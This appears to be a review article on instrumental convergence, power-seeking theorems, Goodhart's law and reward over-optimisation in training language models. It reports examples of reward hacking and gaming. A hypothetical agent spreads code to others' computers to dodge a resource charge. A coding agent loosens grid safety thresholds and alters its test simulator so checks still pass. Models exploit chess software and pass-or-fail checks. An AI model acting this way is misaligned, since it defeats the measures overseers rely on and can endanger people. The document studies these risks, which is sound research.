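The agent may also get around the charge if the designers measure resource use badly. Suppose they count only the computing time billed to the agent's own account. The agent could use one unit of that time to write a program that spreads to other people's computers and does all the checking there. This would incur a charge of 0.000001 and remove practically all of the doubt. Three rounds of checking on its own account would incur a charge of 0.000003 and leave a doubt worth another 0.000001. The agent therefore prefers the program, and nothing then limits the resources it uses. Much simpler systems have exploited flawed measures in a similar way. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts how an agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head and stop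 watering.

Penalising the agent for everyone's use of resources would prevent this trick but give the agent a reason to stop other people from using them. Utility would also no longer have a lower bound. If there is one chance in 10^20 that humanity will spread through space and use 10^30 units, the expected penalty is 10,000, which is ten thousand times the value of the paperclips. The designers could cap the total penalty, but once it reached the cap, using more resources would not add to it.

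Fourie (2025) argues in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* that a system given an end to pursue over a long period also takes on whatever that end requires as a goal, so designers should expect to manage these goals rather than eliminate them. One way to manage them is to penalise resource use, though this works only as well as designers can measure resources and set the penalty. Designers could also have the agent stop at a set level of confidence instead of maximising.

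### Theorems about power

If designers don't know what goal an advanced system will end up with, it matters whether most possible goals lead to seeking power. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues gave this question a precise form. Their agents move between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and maximise the discounted total. The power of a state s is

(1−γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the best return available from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is roughly how well the agent can expect to do from then on, whatever it turns out to want.

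Turner and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the states to find out which actions are best for most goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and settle in one of two places. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to shutdown and the two places in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so a sufficiently patient agent enters the room in the other four. If the room had 99 places and all the rewards were different, the agent would enter in 99% of cases. The general theorem covers cases where one action leads to a region containing a relabelled copy of everything a second action leads to, and the agent can reach each region only by taking the corresponding action. In those cases, the first action is best under at least as many shuffles as the second.

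The theorem doesn't require unbounded utility, since every return is bounded when there are finitely many rewards and the discount factor is below 1. Resources don't appear in it either. Turner and colleagues conjectured from it, but did not prove, that the best policies would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad doubts that counting states reveals much about what an agent will do. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could object that an intelligent agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. But then shutdown being only one state is not good evidence that agents would avoid it.

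Thorstad also points out that an argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power is useful or that many agents would pursue it. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other things. He thinks advanced AI may be similar, and notes that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. That is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict what it would do during a long task.

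### Random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help many people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to gather resources, because that would delay the delivery.

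Gallow then asks what an agent would choose if its desires were random. In a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options or later choices, he finds three biases:

- The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance.
- In many decisions, it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them.
- It tends to choose actions that could lead to more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of 99 others, it will almost certainly wait.

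He finds no general bias towards resources or survival. An agent biased towards options that could lead to later choices might even play Russian roulette repeatedly, if playing kept the game going and the safe option ended it. Others dispute the bias towards keeping one's desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be fully rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

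Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over final outcomes it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the first position extends the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get there. In his model, all utilities lie between 0 and 1, so an agent doesn't need an insatiable goal to seek power.

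Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly about what an agent's goals can cover. Gallow's agent may care about how it reached an outcome, so what it gets by seizing power is never quite the same as what it could have had otherwise. Tarsney's agent cares only about the final outcome, so extra options can't make it worse off. Tarsney accepts that a real agent might dislike seeking power, but argues that if we know nothing about its goals, we should think it just as likely to be drawn to power.

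Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/4 instead of 1/9. The agent with its million paperclips is much like the one that is happy with nine outcomes, because it is almost sure of success and wants power to protect against the little that could still go wrong.

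The convergence thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want such power unless they already expected to do very well or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. The thesis is much less predictive in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and may rule out other things an agent wants. Neither Gallow nor Tarsney shows that real AI systems have random goals, and developers train these systems towards particular goals.

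### Would advanced AI maximise expected utility?

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. The usual argument that advanced AI would do so is that violating the axioms of expected utility theory exposes an agent to guaranteed losses, which a competent system would avoid. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds a gap in this argument, because nobody has shown that violating one of the axioms, Continuity, leads to a guaranteed loss.

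An agent that violates Continuity might refuse to take any risk of some outcome C, however small. It would then pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of C, and would pay the same penny if the risk were a billion times smaller. The agent gets something it wants for its money, though the payment may seem foolish. Bales doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid such payments.

Departing from expected utility in this way would not necessarily limit an agent's pursuit of resources. If the agent considers making exactly one million paperclips more important than any amount of resources, no penalty per unit of resources used will stop it from checking whether it has succeeded.

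An agent that satisfies every axiom, however, might want very little, since its utility could be highest when it does nothing. Bales concludes that, at least sometimes, working out what goals, if any, an advanced system is likely to develop matters more than modelling how it makes decisions.

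## Optimising an imperfect measure without limit

Designers influence a system's goals largely through a proxy, so it is important to know what happens when a capable system maximises that proxy. Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It grew out of the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on British monetary policy.

In the earlier example of a designer who rewards clinic visits, ordinary plans with more visits probably do bring better health, because sick people see a doctor sooner. But the plan with the most visits would call healthy people in every morning, which is nothing like the plans that showed the correlation. A proxy can fail in this way because it leaves out something people value, such as their time, or because it contains errors that a search for high scores will find.

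### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose proxy depends on only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better for the person, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. If the robot's changes to the world eventually settle down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could raise its score by reducing that attribute further and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

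Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is harder still. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

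| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the optimisation helps, but the proxy does not show when further optimisation starts to hurt. By the end, the designers are worse off than if they had never switched the system on. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same eventual loss whichever two attributes the designers reward.

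Here the loss stops at 14.1 because the attributes cannot fall below zero. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that, for every level of utility, however low, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level. If the first fails for some level, a robot can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to that level.

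Diminishing returns can be enough to meet the first condition. It holds if each attribute adds to utility and uses resources separately, if every unit uses at least a fixed amount of resources, and if the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Suppose two attributes x and y, measured from today's levels, share a budget so that x + y = 0, and utility is (1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − e^(−y)). Each term levels off at 1. A robot that moves 10 units from y to x gains almost 1 through x and loses about 22,025 through y. A ceiling on utility therefore doesn't prevent a limitless loss. A floor would limit the loss, although the person could still lose everything above it.

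### Errors with light and heavy tails

Even a proxy that omits nothing contains errors. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An option with a score of 10 then has an expected true value of 5. The probability density of a value a and an error b is proportional to e^(−(a²+b²)/2), so the most likely way to reach a given total is an equal split. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows more generally that the expected true value is the score multiplied by the true value's share of the total variance. A positive score is therefore higher than the expected true value, but the expected true value still rises with the score.

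This changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In the table, the true value is normally distributed, and the error is either normally distributed or has a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x for every x above 1.

| Proxy score of at least | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
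|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.003 |

At a threshold of 3, the two proxies look similar. At 1,000, the options that pass the heavy-tailed proxy are barely better than options picked at random, because such a high score is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from an enormous true value. Heavy-tailed error also makes high scores much easier to find. A score of 10 turns up about once in 940 tries, compared with less than once in a trillion with normal error.

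*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the results in both columns for independent errors. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value back to that of a random option. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

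*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) explains other results that directly compare the tails of true value and error. Where true value has the heavier tail, selection keeps working. As the error's tail becomes heavier by comparison, further selection becomes useless and then harmful, and in some cases true value falls without limit. Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues still consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since errors can grow along any dimension that the proxy ignores. This is a judgement, because the tails can't be measured when the true goal can't be written down.

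### Penalties for drifting

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the proxy, and it is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the score as the chatbot's policy, meaning the probability it gives each possible answer, drifts from its starting point.

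The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the sum, over all answers, of P log(P/Q), where P is an answer's new probability and Q its old one. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed, and large if the chatbot often gives answers it would almost never have given before.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed. However high the target average score and however small the drift allowed, some policy reaches the target within that limit. Suppose one answer in t³ from the starting policy scores above t. A new policy could behave the same way, except that once in every 100,000 answers it gives one that scores above a million. This adds at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. If it instead gave an answer scoring above a billion once in every 100 million, the average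 would also rise by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0000004. If true value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, because the policy has hardly changed.

When scores have an exponential tail, a policy cannot gain much expected score with a negligible divergence. If the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), raising it to 10/t requires a divergence of nearly 10 however large t is, because the negative logarithm of that chance grows in proportion to t. When value and error are independent and both have light tails, and value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty on divergence makes the best policy's expected true value grow without limit.

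The failure theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that training would more often increase both the score and the drift. They are more worried about developers who hold the drift fixed. A system could then keep raising its score by making rare exploits more extreme while the quality of its ordinary answers declined. Bounding the reward would prevent this, though it can distort the objective in other ways.

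They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for the smaller model on 30,000 sequences of random text, and for the larger one on 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for sequences with unusually high scores found none worth exploiting. A chatbot that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise its average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about two small models, but the tests measured the scores instead of the errors, and any search can cover only a tiny fraction of all possible text.

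Light tails are also not enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that scores most answers exactly but adds a normally distributed error, with a standard deviation of 2, to those whose quality is within 1 of the average. Nearly all the highest scores then come from middling answers with large errors, so the average quality of high-scoring answers can't rise more than 1 above the overall average, however high the score. The researchers think a dependence like this explains why over-optimisation occurs in practice even though reward models seem to have light tails.

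### Over-optimisation curves

Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so far that the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Gao and colleagues first measured it carefully in 2022. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, which served as proxies, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

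Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain in true score closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each set-up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. The researchers chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the true score at any given amount of drift. It only had the effect of stopping the training earlier.

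Independent normal errors can explain why the true score rose less than the proxy predicted, but not why it eventually fell. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answer.

A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that the same pattern persists in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and in systems that only select among finished answers.

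The newest measurements concern how much human feedback is worth. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, first derive a limit for answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Drifting further than about log(pM) therefore adds nothing to what is achievable, and it risks over-optimisation.

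They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of quality and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true score achievable by selecting from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, and log M explained 99.0%. The square root also fitted better for the two larger proxies. Under either formula, protection against over-optimisation grows very slowly with more feedback. At the theoretical rate, squaring the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 90 billion would raise the achievable gain by about 41%. They have not yet tested the law with human judges, or by training a policy instead of selecting from or reweighting a fixed pool of answers.

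### Catastrophe with a bounded reward

These curves record worse answers, which are far from disastrous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a wrong objective leads to something much worse. They consider objectives that score outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

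In the model, true reward always lies between −1 and 1. The proxy has a highest-ranked outcome, so it is bounded above too. The danger therefore comes from an agent maximising an imperfect proxy, even when utility is bounded, and capping the designer's own utility function would not remove it.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing an uninformed policy with an uninformed reward function. An uninformed policy reflects no knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants, like a robot with random settings that falls over and lies there. The contemporary value is the highest expected true reward that such a policy can achieve, and it represents how things stand before any AI has had an effect. An uninformed reward function also reflects no knowledge of what the designer wants, but the agent that maximises it understands the environment perfectly. A superintelligent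 robot with a random reward function, for example, might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The primordial value is the highest expected true reward from such an agent.

The theorem matters when the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold. The threshold must be no higher than the contemporary value and no lower than ε, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward that goes with it.

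To stay above a threshold V, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here a is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability ε. For small ε, it is roughly V × log₂(1/ε), which grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome.

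The factor 1/a arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. In a simple version of the proof, outcomes fall at random into 1/a groups, and only one group is attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that ranks highest on the proxy. The top-ranked outcome must therefore be good in most groups, and the designer has to supply about D bits for each.

If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With a at one in a billion, the designer must supply 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for the coding agent because they suppose that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of them. But D counts only the bits needed to find some safe outcome, not the bits needed to describe one in full. D would reach terabytes only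 if safe outcomes were about as rare as one in 2 to the power of several trillion. The theorem shows how the amount of information required grows, but whether that amount is prohibitive depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help in judging another. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and *a* is now the chance of reaching a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. It helps a great deal when they are independent. For example, if a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attainable, the agent can reach the cell 63% of the time, and the factor 1/*a* falls from 1,000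 to about 1.6.

Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent under a limit. It chooses policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the best uninformed policies),

so a small λ keeps it close to harmless behaviour. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ achieve more than the contemporary value, provided that those uninformed policies are sometimes unequally good once the environment and true reward are known. The right amount of constraint thus turns an objective that would be disastrous in the hands of a stronger agent into a useful one. But the theorem only proves that a suitable pair exists. It doesn't tell the designer how to find λ, and the improvement it guarantees could be tiny.

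### From catastrophe to extinction

The strongest claim of this kind is that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, call it the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. It is weak because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation and makes no prediction about how much optimisation will ever occur. The argument runs as follows:

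1. We cannot specify our values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
2. An imperfect goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can dismantle almost anything for resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and environment.
4. A sufficiently powerful agent could get around any restriction, for example by persuading people to help it, copying itself or disabling the mechanism that enforces the restriction.

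Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the claim is true. They ask what a mathematical model would need in order to test it, and conclude that the model could not treat people's concerns as basic variables, would have to include an agent able to take nearly everything apart, and would have to allow for extinction. The recommender model fails the first condition because community well-being is one of its four variables. A model that met every condition might be too complicated to analyse, and an experiment might require building the dangerous system. Current scientific methods may therefore be unable to test the claim.

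### Revised objectives and imperfect optimisers

Designers usually revise the objective they give a system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can work if the robot doesn't waste resources. At each step, the person rewards the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, then changes the proxy or stops the robot before other attributes would add more. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to reward at first, and the designers need only stop the system when all four attributes reach 5. This requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and not to interfere when they do. If the robot might waste resources, the only instruction sure to prevent a loss is to switch off at once.

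Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can patch any failure they have identified, and their theorems cover only objectives fixed in advance. They regard continual learning about human preferences as a promising alternative. Kovarik and colleagues are more doubtful, because a system that keeps learning from human approval may in effect be maximising long-run approval, which is another proxy. Revising the objective is probably the best reply to the theorems, but it relies on people noticing the failure in time, and the grid operators would see passing tests and fewer outages until the blackout.

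Most reward hacking so far, in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective, has done little harm, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. Maier and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the course. They also cite reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 that exploited flaws in chess software to register wins against an engine they could not beat. These cases are weak evidence for or against the risk of catastrophe, because the theory predicts that systems with limited power will do limited damage, and people who expect developers to keep catching such failures predict the same.

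The models' most questionable assumption is near-perfect optimisation. The agent in Marklund and colleagues' first two theorems knows its environment exactly and always finds the best policy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot eventually maximises its proxy. Kovarik and colleagues note that such powerful optimisation may be unachievable. Maier and colleagues argue that training never fully achieves its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and developers stop early. But whatever goal the system does learn is, they argue, another imperfect proxy. Because nobody can tell in advance at what point optimising it further will do harm, they conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

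That conclusion assumes that trained systems will pursue their learned goals hard enough for the imperfect measure to fail. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a system still behaves like an optimiser after training. Over-optimisation doesn't require a perfect optimiser, since choosing the best of a few thousand answers can be enough to cause it. But the experiments showing this measured only the quality of a chatbot's answers, so the claim that over-optimisation leads to catastrophe still depends on the theorems and their assumptions.

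## Rewards that level off in training

The scores used to train chatbots usually have no upper limit. Developers can impose one when they turn a score into a reward, which often delays over-optimisation or makes it milder but doesn't correct mistakes in the score itself.

### Where the scores come from

Most reward models are language models in which developers have replaced the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, describe the usual design, in which this layer is linear and so can output any real number. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

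σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The function σ, called the sigmoid, converts a lead of 0 points into a probability of 50%, 2.2 points into 90%, 4.6 into 99% and 6.9 into 99.9%. If people always chose A, a larger lead would always fit their choices slightly better, so no finite lead would fit best.

A reward model's fit depends only on the differences between its scores. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A score of 7 could therefore belong to a good answer or a bad one.

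Raw scores also exaggerate small improvements near the top. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare an answer that has a 99% chance of beating a good reference answer with one that has a 99.9% chance. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the raw scores differ by 2.3 points. Training with a KL penalty of weight γ ideally multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/γ). This raises the second answer's probability relative to the first tenfold when γ is 1, and about 11 billionfold when γ is 0.1.

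Very high scores are often a sign of error, because a search for them also finds the reward model's mistakes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The chatbot kept apologising until training collapsed. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot that was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. It praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices. They also compared the reward model's predicted chance of beating a reference answer with the verdicts of a separate judge. The two agreed fairly well up to a predicted chance of about 80%, but less well above that. For a single answer, 80% corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference.

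### Clipping, discounting and sigmoids

The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces a score r with min(r, c) for some ceiling c. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one method that caps the reward for each step in a chain of reasoning and another that limits how much the reward can change between neighbouring steps. Both are meant to stop a model from collecting reward by repeating itself. A positive cap alone would not prevent this, since every additional step could still add to the total.

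Discounting limits the return over a long run to r/(1−γ), where r is the most that any step can earn and γ is now the discount factor. But it doesn't limit the score for a single step. A chatbot typically gets its score at the end of an answer. If the answer has 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and γ is 0.999, a mistaken score of a million still counts as about 600,000 at the first token.

The other two remedies use the difference between the answer's score and that of a reference answer to the same prompt. Taking the difference removes the arbitrary constant. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of its sigmoid, log σ(r − r_ref). This is almost a straight line well below the reference and levels off at 0 above it, so it has an upper limit but no lower one. In their example, with γ at 1, the better answer now gains less than 1% on the other. Fu and colleagues use the sigmoid itself,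 σ(r − r_ref), averaged over one or more reference answers. The sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1, and equals the predicted probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference.

The table compares these rewards with a cap of 5 on the lead. The last column shows σ(3(d − 3)), where d is the lead. Fu and colleagues tested this curve as a contrast.

| Lead over reference | Capped at 5 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid | Slow-start sigmoid |
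|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | −5.01 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.500 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.13 | 0.881 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.007 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.00005 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A bounded reward defeats the earlier trick of giving, once in every 100,000 answers, an answer that scores a million. With the sigmoid, this trick adds at most 0.00001 to the average reward instead of 10.

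If the reference is too low, the reward levels off while the answers are still poor, and if it is too high, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line and changes little. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set it at the 85th percentile score among 64 answers from the starting model. The transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw score at every amount of drift they tested. The chatbot also relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made the results worse.

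### Testing the shape of the curve

Fu and colleagues compared these methods on Gemma2-2B, a small open model, using about 33,000 training examples. Their reward model predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. They trained the chatbot with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. They then used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the trained chatbot's answers with those of the starting model.

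First they varied the limits on the raw score. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score the chatbot reached but increased how often its answers won. Lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. They concluded that the reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. The slow-start curve supported the second principle, since it led to fewer wins early in training and over-optimisation followed later.

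The slow-start curve is nearly 700 times flatter than the ordinary sigmoid at a lead of 0, where training starts, so the chatbot gets little guidance early on. The curve rises mostly between leads of 2 and 4. Its failure is good evidence that a ceiling isn't enough, but weaker evidence that the reward should level off gradually, because the curve is also steepest where the reward model's predictions are already unreliable.

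The next table shows results after one pass through the training data. Win rates are against the starting model on a set of test prompts, AlpacaEval 2.0, and are adjusted for response length. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
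| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Merged from five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of the lead | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping around the running average failed completely, probably because the ceiling rises with the average as the chatbot finds higher-scoring answers. Rescaling, which keeps every reward between 0 and 1, did almost as well as the sigmoid, but its advantage faded during a second pass through the data, while the sigmoid's win rate held up.

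The sigmoid's benefit varied between models and training methods. With PPO and raw scores, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama3.1-8B's also collapsed, and the sigmoid prevented both failures. Qwen3-4B's win rate never collapsed, so it had little to gain from the sigmoid. Even where the sigmoid helped, it did little to improve the best checkpoint, the saved version with the highest win rate. It mainly kept the win rate high for longer, so developers could be less exact about when to stop training.

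Fu and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from steadier training. PPO relies on a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, which is harder when scores are huge. They found a smaller effect with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. When they used GRPO on Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores, but only to about 62% with the sigmoid.

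The way GRPO calculates rewards may be another reason. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If a group contains two answers with leads of 8 and 10, the sigmoid gives them almost equal rewards, 0.99966 and 0.99995. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into −1 and +1, exactly as it would with the raw scores, so GRPO undoes the sigmoid's flattening.

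### Pass-or-fail rewards

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Models exploit these rewards too, even though they are bounded between 0 and 1.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied requests with extra constraints that a program can check, such as a required length. Judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one question 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied with "No." and the digits 0 to 4, which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

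Training on such checks made this kind of failure more common. Across five model settings with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of prompts whose constraints the models met rose from 27% to 45%, but average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the models passed the check both before and after training.

To protect quality, Yoon and colleagues added a bonus based on likelihood, meaning how probable the starting model would find the answer if it saw only the request, without the constraints. They measured this as the average log-probability per token. For each prompt they set a lower limit, the likelihood of the starting model's own answer to the request with its constraints, and an upper limit, the likelihood of its answer to the request alone. The reward then works as follows:

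- Below the lower limit, the answer earns only its score from the checks.
- Between the limits, it earns a bonus of 0.1 as well, provided it meets at least one constraint.
- Above the upper limit, it earns nothing.

They tested each part of this rule on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
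| Checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Bonus rises with likelihood, up to 0.1 | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Both limits | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| No upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
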